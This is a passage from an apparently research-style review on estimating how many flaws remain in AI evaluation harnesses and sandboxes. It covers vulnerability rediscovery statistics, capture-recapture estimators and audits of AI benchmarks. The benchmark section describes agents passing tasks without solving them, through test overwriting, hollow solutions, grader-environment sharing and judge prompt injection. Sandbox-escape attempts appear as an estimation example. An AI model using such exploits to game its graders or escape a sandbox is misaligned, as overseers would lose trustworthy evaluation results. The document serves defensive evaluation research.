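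The October version removed cases where ClusterFuzz had only rediscovered its own bug, but kept those where ClusterFuzz and an outsider found the same bug, on the grounds that attackers can use fuzzers too. Whether those cases belong in the rediscovery rate depends on how the rate is used. Estimating how many flaws remain requires independent searches, and two runs of the same tool are not independent. But if the concern is whether an attacker will find a particular flaw, it doesn't matter if the attacker uses the same tool as someone else.

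People don't search fully independently either. Herr and colleagues note that when a well-known researcher finds flaws in a program, others start searching it too. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that everyone swarms to a piece of code after the first disclosure.

### Whether flaws run out

Security researchers have long disagreed about whether vulnerabilities are sparse enough to run out as people find and fix them, or so dense that fixing a few makes no practical difference. The answer affects how much safety an evaluator gains from a patch.

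Suppose an attacker knows three flaws that each allow escape from a sandbox, and the defenders fix ten flaws without knowing which three the attacker knows. If the sandbox had 12 flaws before the fixes, there is a 55% chance that the defenders fixed all three. If it had 120, the chance is 0.04%, and the attacker can almost certainly still escape. The fixes also remove most of the flaws a new attacker could discover if there were 12, but only a twelfth of them if there were 120.

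Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If people still find flaws as fast as ever after years of fixes, the fixes have barely reduced the supply, and the effort may have achieved little. According to Ablon and Bogart, Bruce Schneier also thinks vulnerabilities are plentiful, while Dan Geer argued in 2014 that they are sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them.

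Andy Ozment answered Rescorla in 2005. Herr and colleagues report that he fitted reliability-engineering models, which estimate the total number of flaws from the pace of discovery, to data on the BSD operating system. He also found that Microsoft had credited more than one finder for just under 8% of vulnerabilities in its bulletins from 2002 to 2004. If independent searchers keep finding the same flaws, the number they can find must be limited. Ozment and Schechter later concluded from their study of OpenBSD that its security was improving with age.

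Later evidence mostly favours Ozment, at least for OpenBSD and Firefox. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both projects became less vulnerable, although their developers were not necessarily writing more secure code. This fits the view that repairs, rather than better programming, were reducing the number of flaws.

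However, a slowdown in discovery may only mean that people are looking elsewhere, as with Red Hat Linux 6.2. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's code rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

Low rediscovery rates are also ambiguous. Ablon and Bogart say their small overlap could mean that flaws are dense or that they are very hard to find. If every flaw were equally easy to find and searches were independent, the overlap between two searches could be used to estimate the total, as capture-recapture methods do. But flaws clearly differ in how easy they are to find. If all of Chrome's had been equally easy to find, a rediscovery rate of 10.8% would imply that about 6% of the rediscovered flaws had two or more duplicates, but Herr and colleagues found about 20%. In Android the expected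 share would be about 12%, and they found around 30%. Some of the excess arose because some flaws stayed unpatched for longer, but many were probably just easier to spot.

So both camps may be right about different flaws. A program can have a few shallow flaws that everyone finds and many deep ones that hardly anyone finds. Fixing the shallow ones would then remove most of a weak attacker's options but leave a strong attacker with plenty. A grader of a few thousand lines is probably closer to the sparse case, where each repair matters, while an operating system kernel is probably closer to the dense one.

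### Duplicate reports since AI began searching

In a comment that Willison (2026) republished in April, the developer Willy Tarreau said reports to the Linux kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by early 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct. There were also daily cases of two people reporting the same bug, often after using similar tools. Tarreau said this had never happened before.

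The clearest estimate comes from the Samba file-sharing project. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were being reported more than once, while the invalid reports seemed to be wrong in different ways. If that pattern is general, a second report of a flaw is some evidence that the flaw is real. Bagnall was replying to Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who had seen separate groups using language models report the same issue during the embargo, when a flaw is meant to stay secret while developers prepare a fix.

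The Samba estimate of a third is well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, but the comparison is rough. The estimate is one developer's impression of one project, it includes flaws of every severity, and there is no earlier Samba figure to compare it with. Tarreau's before-and-after account of a single list is stronger evidence that duplicates have become more common, although it gives no rate.

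Most of the increase seems to come from people running the same tools. Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, gives the same explanation in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Ten people who give the same model the same code are closer to one searcher than to ten, so duplicate reports don't prove that few flaws remain. They also mean that if one person can find a flaw with a model, others using that model are likely to find it too.

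Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) reports that the kernel's maintainers now tell contributors, in new documentation, to treat AI-found vulnerabilities as public in most cases, because secrecy achieves little if several people can find the same flaw with common tools. As a result, some kernel flaws will be public before there is a fix. They are still zero-days in the sense of being unpatched, but an agent with internet access might be able to read about them.

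It is harder to establish whether flaws now survive for less time. In May, curl was receiving reports four to five times as fast as in 2024, according to a Stenberg post quoted in Willison (2026). A month earlier, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, slightly above its 2024 level. Together, these figures imply that curl was confirming at least four times as many vulnerabilities per month as in 2024. Unless its developers have been adding flaws just as quickly, the remaining flaws must, on average, be on track to be found sooner.

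The average age of flaws at discovery may rise at first, even as the remaining flaws become likely to be found sooner, because a new tool searching a long-established program turns up flaws that people have missed for ten or fifteen years. Stenberg lists large batches of fixes from spring 2026, including 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and 127 in Chrome, up from 30, and remarks that these bugs already existed.

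Curl's experience offers some support to both sides of the sparse-or-dense dispute. AI tools found many more flaws in its code even though it was already among the most thoroughly examined in the world, which suggests that deep flaws were plentiful. But Stenberg observes that new findings tend to be less serious, and he expects the rate of discovery to slow eventually. Perhaps the serious flaws within reach of current tools are running out.

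A flaw can remain after it is found if nobody has time to fix it. Stenberg cites a $315 AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application that produced 3,560 findings. Checking them would have cost about $128,000 in engineers' time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw findings shrank to 99 checked reports for six projects. Some companies have reacted by paying for fewer reports. Google temporarily stopped rewards for flaws in open-source software because its staff could not keep up, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). Such pauses could make duplicates look rarer than they are, since people may not report flaws if they are not paid.

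All this evidence comes from software with many outside users. Flaws in a private grader last until someone on the team finds them or rewrites the code. Auditing the grader with the same model that will later take the test should help more than the 2017 rates suggest, because two copies of a model tend to find the same flaws. But the audit may miss flaws that a stronger model would find.

A flaw in a borrowed component stays in the harness until the evaluators install the fix, which may be months after the vendor releases it. Bagnall warns that language models also make it easier to work out an exploit from a patch or a security announcement. A sandbox that runs last year's version of a package mirror may therefore be at more risk from flaws with published fixes than from flaws that nobody has found.

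## Estimating the flaws that no search has found

When several people search the same software, the overlap between the flaws they find can be used to roughly estimate how many they all missed. Statisticians have developed estimators based on this overlap, mostly for biologists counting animals they could not all see. These estimators don't require a figure for flaws per line of code. But most of them give too low a total when the searchers tend to miss the same flaws, which is a serious problem if the searchers are copies of one AI model.

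### Capture-recapture

*The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains the basic method with frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and releases them. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs, and six have marks. About a tenth of the second catch is marked, so the first catch was probably about a tenth of the pond's frogs, which puts the total at roughly 424 (41 × 62 / 6).

For flaws, two teams audit the same harness separately. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it is just as good at finding the flaws that the first team missed, its 30 finds are 30% of the total, which must be 100. With n₁ and n₂ for the two teams' finds, m for the overlap and N for the total, the assumption is that m/n₁ = n₂/N, and so

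N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The teams have found 58 different flaws between them, so an estimated 42 remain.

The formula is unreliable when the overlap is small, and gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, reduces this problem. It gives 97 flaws instead of 100, and 377 frogs instead of 424.

A bigger problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a harness has 200 flaws. Each team has a 60% chance of finding each of 40 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 160 hard ones. Each team finds about 32 flaws. About 15 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy, and the estimate is 69. If the two teams have the same chance of finding any given flaw, the estimate comes out near N/(1 + c²), where N is the true number of flaws and c is the standard deviation of those chances across flaws divided by their mean. Here c² is about 1.9,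 so the estimate is almost two thirds too low.

Shared blind spots make this worse. If the harness had another 50 flaws that neither team could find, the lists would be the same and so would the estimate. But if one team concentrates on the grader and the other on the sandbox, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. Both teams therefore have to search the whole harness.

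Software engineers have tried the method on inspections, in which several people read the same design or code for faults. Geer describes a 1993 simulation by Vander Wiel and Votta that tested how much the result is distorted when some faults are harder to find than others and some reviewers are more skilled. They recommended sorting faults into groups of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately, as long as more than one reviewer finds some of the faults in each group. Hard flaws often fail that condition. In the example above, the two teams would on average find only 0.4 hard flaws in common, out of 160.

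In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested capture-recapture models on data from real inspections. With too few inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. The paper recommended the jackknife, an estimator that allows for some faults being harder to find than others. For security flaws, Geer suggested hiring at least three independent teams to attack the same target.

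### Chao's estimator and the Good-Turing estimate

Once there are several searches, the best evidence about undiscovered flaws is the number that searchers have only just managed to find. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator uses the flaws that turned up in exactly one search (f₁) and in exactly two (f₂). If n searches have found S different flaws, the estimate is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

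Suppose five auditors find 50 flaws, of which 20 were found by only one auditor each and eight by exactly two. The estimated total is 50 + 0.8 × 400/16, or 70. Chao meant this as a lower bound, because a harness could have any number of extremely obscure flaws without affecting the counts. With only two searches, the formula is nearly the same as capture-recapture, and it gives 102 for the two teams above.

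The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next find will be new. It is the number of flaws found exactly once divided by the total number of finds. If a bounty programme has received 200 valid reports, and 30 of them describe flaws that nobody else has reported, the chance that the next valid report describes a new flaw is about 15%. This doesn't show how many flaws remain, because the 15% could come from ten fairly obscure flaws or from a thousand very obscure ones.

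In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied both estimates to fuzzing, which tests software with automatically generated inputs. Böhme counted the different paths that inputs took through the code, because crashes are too rare to measure progress. In 12 hours, the fuzzer AFL ran 63.6 million inputs through an image library and found 4,944 paths. It had taken 447 of them only once and 70 only twice. The Good-Turing estimate is 447 divided by 63.6 million, or one new path for every 142,000 inputs. Chao's estimator adds 447²/140, or about 1,427 undiscovered paths, for a total of 6,371.

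The estimated total was unstable during the same run. Böhme's figures imply an estimate of about 5,200 paths after 24 hours. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408, so the 24-hour estimate was too low and the 12-hour one was probably too high.

Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, tested how well seven such estimators predicted the number of code blocks a fuzzer could reach. On five tiny programs where they knew the right answer, six of the seven came within 15% on average after an initial period, and the jackknife did best. On six real programs, the fuzzer usually went on to reach more code than the estimators had predicted it could. For the video program FFmpeg, the highest of the seven estimates after one day was 17,237 blocks, but the fuzzer had reached 22,555 after a week. The jackknife's one-day estimates were among the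 worst, at about 15,400.

More elaborate statistics have not solved this. In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) fitted six probability distributions to data from seven programs. The best-fitting distribution gave estimates no more accurate than those from the older methods.

A good fuzzer learns as it runs, which complicates these estimates because later inputs are not drawn in the same way as earlier ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias, meaning that the chance of discovering a particular error rises during the run. An AI agent that reads its own failed attempts before trying again presumably has the same effect on the estimates.

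### When every flaw has its own discovery rate

A more realistic model gives each flaw i its own discovery rate, λᵢ, which is the chance of finding it per unit of search effort. In a very short stretch of effort dt, the searcher misses the flaw with probability 1 − λᵢdt. Multiplying these probabilities together over a total effort t gives e^(−λᵢt). The expected number of flaws found is therefore

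F(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−λᵢt))

Suppose a grader has three flaws, with discovery rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.001 per hour. In ten hours, an auditor can expect to find 1.00 + 0.63 + 0.01, or 1.64 of them. Searching for 100 hours raises the expected number to only 2.10, less than half a flaw more for ten times the work. The rates depend on the searcher as well as the flaw, so a more capable agent would have higher ones.

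New finds arrive at a rate of Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢt). Most of this sum comes from flaws with a λ near 1/t, because the auditor has probably already found those with a high λ, and those with a very low λ almost never turn up. No single flaw can contribute more than 1/(e × t), or about 0.37/t, so N flaws can contribute at most 0.37N/t, whatever their individual rates. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield used this bound in the 1990s to predict the worst failure rate that a program could have after a given period of use.

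Robert Brady, Ross Anderson and Robin Ball argued in a related 1999 result that, in a large system that has already had a lot of testing, doubling the total testing time only roughly halves the failure rate. This is slower than the exponential fall one might hope for, and it happens when flaws are spread over a very wide range of discovery rates. Suppose ten flaws have discovery rates between 0.1 and 1 per hour, ten more have rates between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on down. Each tenfold increase in testing time then finds about ten more flaws. After 100 hours a new one turns up about every 23 hours, and after 1,000 hours about every 230.

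Fuzzing data have a similar shape. Liyanage and colleagues plotted a week of results for 32 programs, and for 22 of them, each tenfold increase in running time added about the same amount to the code reached. These results measure code reached rather than flaws found, so they support the model only indirectly.

The model may also help explain why Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. A rate proportional to 1/t drops quickly at first but falls by only a fifth between the eighth year and the tenth. That decline would be hard to detect in a few dozen reports.

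### Whether discoveries are independent

All these formulas assume that finding one flaw doesn't affect the chance of finding another. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, tested this on eight years of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD. He listed them in order of discovery and labelled each by type. If discoveries were independent, each type should appear at random points in the list. The Wald-Wolfowitz runs test checks whether a type is more bunched or more evenly spread than chance would explain.

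Of the 17 types Ozment defined, six failed the test at the 5% level, when chance alone would make about one fail. With a coarser official classification, two of the ten types failed. Ozment had already merged discoveries that were obviously related, so the original list was probably even less random. Passing the test doesn't prove that discoveries of a given type are independent, since they could be related in ways the test can't detect.

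Ozment says discoveries bunch together because people learn of a new type of flaw, start looking in a new place, or get a new tool. For example, nobody reported a vulnerability in OpenBSD's copy of the version-control program CVS for five years, and then people found nine within a year.

Counting related vulnerabilities as separate discoveries can distort forecasts based on past discoveries. Ozment tried seven reliability models on the vulnerabilities that dated from the first version he studied, and none of them fitted. After he merged 32 related vulnerabilities into 14 discoveries, two models fitted, and they predicted 68 and 52 further discoveries over the next ten years. In *Software Security Growth Modeling* (2005), Ozment had also found that the models passed their tests only on data that excluded dependent discoveries. By 2007 he considered his earlier use of such models theoretically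 unsound, though he still found evidence that discovery in OpenBSD was slowing.

An auditor of a harness can at least merge findings in the same way. If someone finds a folder that the agent should not be able to write to, then checks every other folder and finds four more, the five are better counted as one discovery.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

An evaluator often has no flaws to count because an agent has failed every attempt to escape from a sandbox. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n attempts that all fail, one can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 attempts. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

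After 300 failed attempts, the chance of escape per attempt could still be 1%, which would make at least one escape 95% likely in the next 300. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about safety-critical software in 1993. Someone with no prior opinion should give a system that has run for some time without failing only about an even chance of running for as long again. If every value of the chance of escape per attempt is equally likely beforehand, then after 300 failures the chance that the next 300 attempts all fail is 301/601, or just over 50%.

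Evaluators usually have some prior opinion, perhaps because the sandbox is simple or because experts have reviewed it. But few people could justify a full probability distribution for p. Littlewood, Strigini, Bishop and colleagues therefore developed conservative Bayesian methods, in which the evaluator states only one or two beliefs and the calculation uses the worst distribution consistent with them.

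Suppose an evaluator believes, with probability P, that the sandbox has no path out that this agent could use, and has no other opinion about p. After n failed attempts, the chance that the next n will also fail is at least the smallest value of

(P + (1 − P)x²) / (P + (1 − P)x)

where x is the chance that a sandbox with a usable path would have survived the first n attempts. When P is 50%, the worst value of x is 0.41 and the result is 83%. When P is 10%, the result is 48%. When P is zero, the method guarantees nothing, however many attempts have failed. The evaluator therefore needs some reason other than the failed attempts to believe that the sandbox is secure.

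The Good-Turing method gives another limit by estimating the chance that the next input does something new. If a fuzzing run has found no errors, that chance is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. Böhme's run on the image library produced no crashes, and the bound after 12 hours was about seven in a million. The rule of three gives a limit about 150 times lower for the same run. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) found that the Good-Turing figure substantially overstates the risk. A tester who waited for it to fall below a chosen threshold would run the fuzzer seven times longer than one who used the paper's estimator.

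Both limits apply only if future attempts are like past ones. An evaluator who switches to a new model or gives the old one a new tool has to start counting again.

### Two audits by copies of one model

The easiest way to get two audits is to run the same AI model twice. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had each of 24 model set-ups search the same code twice. The code was for a gateway that passes requests to language models, which is similar to some of the software in an evaluation harness. The 48 runs found 265 different confirmed security flaws, so the code contains at least that many. Capture-recapture on each pair of runs gives an estimate of the total to compare with this minimum.

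| Model | First run | Second run | Found in both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 137 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 62 | 120 |
| Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 |

All 24 estimates are too low, and GLM-5.3's is the highest. Gemma's second run found everything its first run had found, so the formula implies that no flaws remain, but there were at least 242 more. For GLM-5.3, Chapman's correction also gives 178 and Chao's estimator gives 179. The jackknife, which for two searches adds half the number of flaws found only once, gives 199.

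Searching with different models improves the estimate. Of the 265 flaws found, 38 were each found by only one model, and treating the 24 set-ups as separate searches gives a jackknife estimate of about 301 flaws in total. Even this could be too low, because every set-up used the same screening program to choose which files to examine. If that program skipped a file, all 24 set-ups would miss the flaws in it.

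*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) measured a blind spot of this kind. Its scanner uses rules drawn from past vulnerabilities to pick out suspicious places in code, and a language model then judges each one. The scanner was run ten times with the same model on an old version of the image library Pillow. Each run reported between 125 and 147 places, and together the runs reported 243 different ones. Chao's estimator gave a total of about 302. People had since disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version. The rules and filters had excluded 16 of them before the model judged any code, so more runs could not have found them. The ten runs reported four of the other five.

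Changing the model made little difference here. Wu and colleagues ran six other models on the same suspicious places, and the strongest found almost nothing that the ten original runs had not already reported. Combining different scanning systems helped more. On an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, Wu and colleagues' own system found 35 of 64 vulnerabilities that were discovered later, while several systems together found 43. All of them missed the other 21, including four in file types that none of the systems could read.

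The Good-Turing estimate is less affected by shared blind spots, because it predicts only what another run of the same search would add. It is still rough after two runs. On Pillow, each of two runs typically reported about 32 places that the other did not, which would predict about 32 new places in a third run, but the third run added 18 on average. After ten runs, 55 places had appeared in only one run, so the estimate predicts between five and six new places in an eleventh.

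False reports can inflate these estimates. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells security scanners, compared five identical scans by language models. Of the flaws found by both the models and Snyk's own scanner, 85% appeared in all five of the models' scans. Of the models' 161 other reports, only 14% appeared in every scan, and 80 appeared in just one. Some of those 80 may be real flaws, but many may be mistakes. Including them would lead Chao's estimator to add about 107 undetected flaws. Evaluators should therefore confirm reports before counting them.

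If both audits find nothing and each counts as one trial, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a third audit would find something is 78%, which is too high to be of much use. Counting each attempt within the audits as a trial gives a much lower limit, but those attempts may not be independent. Wu and colleagues had their model judge suspicious places in batches. When its verdict on one place changed between runs, its verdicts on others in the same batch tended to change too. A hundred attempts in one session may therefore count as far fewer than a hundred independent trials.

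Blind spots that both audits share matter less if the model that ran the audits will also take the test. For this to hold, the auditors need the same tools and at least as many attempts as the agent will have in the test.

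## What audits of AI benchmarks have found

Researchers have searched many public AI benchmarks for scoring flaws. Their counts are a better guide to the number of flaws in a new grader than counts from operating systems or web applications. In the largest audits, about a fifth of individual tasks had an exploitable flaw, and nine of ten popular benchmarks had a weakness that gave full or nearly full marks for no work. But some searches were much more thorough than others, and some widely quoted figures include tests that are wrong but not exploitable.

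### Ten benchmarks and 219 findings

Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks that were either regularly used by AI companies or among the newest coding tests. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, look for eight classes of flaw drawn from past incidents, and then write an exploit that aims for the highest possible score without solving any tasks.

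| Class | What goes wrong | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| V1: isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| V2: answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| V3: remote code execution | The grader runs something the agent wrote as code | 2 |
| V4: judge prompt injection | The agent's text can sway a language model that grades it | 0 |
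| V5: weak string matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the right words | 1 |
| V6: evaluation logic gaps | The grader skips a check or tests something easier than the task | 1 |
| V7: trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results the agent could have altered | 4 |
| V8: excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require | 0 |

The last column adds up to 14 because four benchmarks had two main flaws.

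The scan produced 219 findings, most of them in V2, V3, V6 and V7. BenchJack records these as detected but not verified, and some may not be exploitable. Some may also be duplicates, because the scan checks each class separately and the classes overlap. For example, Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified to illustrate V1 in one place and list its main flaw as V7 in another.

The ten exploits are much better evidence, because Wang and colleagues ran them. Each exploit had to start the benchmark in the official way, without changing its files beforehand, and use only actions open to a model under test. A further check compared each exploit with these rules. The exploits got full marks on every task in SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks), SWE-bench Pro (731), OSWorld (369), WebArena (812), FrontierSWE (17) and Terminal-Bench. They also succeeded on 74 of 75 tasks in MLE-bench, 5,000 of 5,030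 in NetArena and 79 of 88 in SkillsBench. In AgentBench, the exploit worked on only 300 of 903 tasks, all of one type.

The WebArena result is probably higher than a real run would produce, because the program that stood in for the model also answered WebArena's requests to its language-model judge. An agent under test could not normally do this.

### Why a flaw affects one task or all of them

Most of the flaws BenchJack found affect either one task or all of them, because benchmarks have both shared and task-specific parts. The same programs start the sandbox, collect the submission and record the score for every task, so a mistake in them affects every task. Each task also has its own instructions, tests and answer key, and a mistake in those usually affects only that task.

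The average of about 22 findings per benchmark is little help in judging how far to trust a score, because some flaws affect many more tasks than others. Suppose two benchmarks each have 500 tasks and 22 exploitable flaws. In the first, each flaw affects a different task, so an agent could cheat on 4.4% of the tasks. In the second, 21 flaws affect one task each, but the last is in the shared grading program, so an agent could cheat on all 500.

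The average also mixes benchmarks of very different sizes. If the shared programs have s flaws and each of T tasks has p flaws of its own on average, the expected total is

s + pT

The ten benchmarks contain between 17 and 5,030 tasks, so the number of tasks with their own flaws could differ about 300-fold between benchmarks even if their builders were equally careful. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate the chance of a flaw that affects every task separately from the share of tasks that have their own flaws.

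### Flaws in individual tasks

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures for single tasks. The study used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to probe 1,860 tasks from five collections of command-line tests. The models were prompted to look for ways to pass without solving the task, but could not see the grader's code. A task counted as exploitable if at least one attempt passed and a language-model judge decided that the agent had cheated.

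By this definition, 409 tasks (22%) were exploitable, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The judge was necessary because many agents solved the task properly despite being told to cheat. It classed 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as exploits. Zeng and colleagues manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no false positives. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of the 409 could still be false positives, but this estimate assumes a random sample, which the first 49 were not.

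In *Terminal Wrench*, an earlier report on the same project, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) also started with 1,860 tasks and found 3,632 successful exploit attempts, but they confirmed only 331 tasks as exploitable (18%), including 14 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They had narrowed the tasks to 395 candidates before the final round. Zeng and colleagues' later total of 409 is higher, so they must have added tasks or counted differently. The two reports give similar overall shares, but the share for Terminal-Bench 2.0 could be anywhere from 16% to 53%, depending on which report is right.

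Both figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 are also out of date. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review.

In the earlier report, the exploitable share ranged from 12.9% in OpenThoughts-TB-dev to 24.0% in Terminal-Bench Pro across the five collections. It varied far less than the density of scanner warnings in the PHP applications, which differed more than seventyfold. However, some of the collections share tasks, and all five contain the same general kind of test.

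A task with one exploit often has others. In one task, which asked for a virtual display, agents found three unrelated ways to pass without setting one up. Bercovich and colleagues sorted the 3,632 successful attempts into eleven overlapping categories, and the average attempt fell into nearly two. The most common category, hollow solutions that passed the tests but did no real work, included 62% of attempts. Agents replaced or altered system tools or libraries in 12%. Bercovich and colleagues describe the exploits as specific to each task, but some in this last group may reflect weaknesses that many tasks share.

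These results suggest that BenchJack missed most single-task flaws. The benchmarks it scanned contain about 3,600 tasks, not counting NetArena, which generates its tasks from templates. If 22% of them had flaws of their own, nearly 800 tasks would be affected, but the scan listed only 219 findings of all kinds. The tasks in the two studies differ, and one finding can cover several tasks, but neither seems likely to explain the whole gap.

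### How much the count depends on the search

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed ten popular benchmarks using a checklist they had compiled from earlier problems and testing guides. They assessed whether each task could be solved if and only if the agent had the ability being tested, and whether a pass meant that the agent had completed the task. Seven benchmarks failed the first check and seven failed the second. The researchers then ran experiments to confirm the problems and measure their effects.

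*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the same work, explains that the failures on the first question include impossible tasks as well as shortcuts, so seven in ten is not the rate of exploitable benchmarks. Of the newly discovered problems that Zhu and colleagues measured, only one gave credit on every task, a flaw in SWE-Lancer that let the agent overwrite the tests.

Zhu and colleagues estimated that problems in WebArena's grading inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues later used an automated attacker to get full marks on all 812 of its tasks, a much larger effect even if part of it came from the stand-in answering for the judge.

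Wang and colleagues also found more flaws when they kept searching. Their exploits scored 73% on OSWorld in April, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), and 100% in their May paper. After a coding agent repaired the flaws, a fresh audit still found new exploits for most of the ten benchmarks.

Access to the grader's code also helps a model cheat. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts to cheat on each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. It succeeded at least once on 87% of them without the code and on all of them with it. The tasks were not a random sample, because each needed a legitimate solution that the researchers could replay. But the result suggests that many of the tasks that passed the 1,860-task audit also have flaws. That audit began with more than 40,000 attempts, or about 22 per task. If 22 similar attempts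 all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be about 13%.

Another Berkeley scan used language models and conventional code analysis on 13 benchmarks and produced 45 exploits, each with a working demonstration. This is about 3.5 exploits per benchmark, roughly a sixth of the number of findings BenchJack reported per benchmark. The two scans shared only five benchmarks and used different methods, so the share of scanner findings that lead to a working exploit may not be a sixth.

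The scan's developers also tested it on 50 issues that people had already reported in Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench and KernelBench. It detected all 50, but only after the developers had repeatedly improved it on those same issues. The result therefore shows only that the scan can detect problems its developers already knew about. If the scan had detected 50 out of 50 issues that weren't used to improve it, that would have implied a detection rate of at least 94% with 95% confidence. Reported problems are also probably easier to find than unreported ones.

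### Tests that are merely wrong

Benchmark audits often group together errors from lenient tests, which accept wrong or missing work, and errors from strict tests, which reject correct work, although only the errors from lenient tests are scoring flaws.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives the best-known figure about that benchmark. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, and the rate among tasks that models usually pass is probably much lower. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that incorrect solutions can pass, which is the opposite error. Zhu and colleagues mention a better figure for that error, from earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct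 repair.

SWE-bench Pro has both broken tasks and scoring flaws. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, these tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading. The same article reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. Rewriting the broken tasks would not have fixed that scoring flaw or the one that let Wang and colleagues get full marks on all 731 tasks.

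Answer keys can also be wrong. EVMBench tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits such contracts, reviewed the most recent part of the benchmark and concluded that four of the vulnerabilities labelled as high severity do not exist. The whole benchmark has 120 vulnerabilities, so at least 3% of its answer key is wrong. Agents get credit for repeating these mistaken reports and lose it for correctly dismissing them, but this gives them no general way to cheat. OpenZeppelin also warns that recent models have probably seen many of the answers in training, which would also distort scores but is a problem with the choice of questions rather than a flaw in the software.

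| Benchmark | Problem | Source | Size | Scoring flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agent can overwrite the tests | Zhu and colleagues | All tasks | Yes |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success | Zhu and colleagues | 38% of tasks | Yes |
| KernelBench | Tests miss errors in the agent's code | Zhu and colleagues | Scores 31 points too high | Yes |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Grader relies on outdated web pages | Zhu and colleagues | Scores 28 points too low | No |
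| SWE-bench Verified | Tests reject correct solutions | OpenAI | At least 59.4% of audited tasks | No |
| SWE-bench Pro | Strict, vague or misleading tasks | OpenAI | About 30% of tasks | Mostly no |
| EVMBench | Answer key lists false vulnerabilities | OpenZeppelin | At least 4 of 120 entries | No |

### Whether two audits overlap enough for capture-recapture

Capture-recapture does not work on these audits because it needs lists of scoring flaws that can be matched across independent searches of the same software, and no two of the audits provide them.

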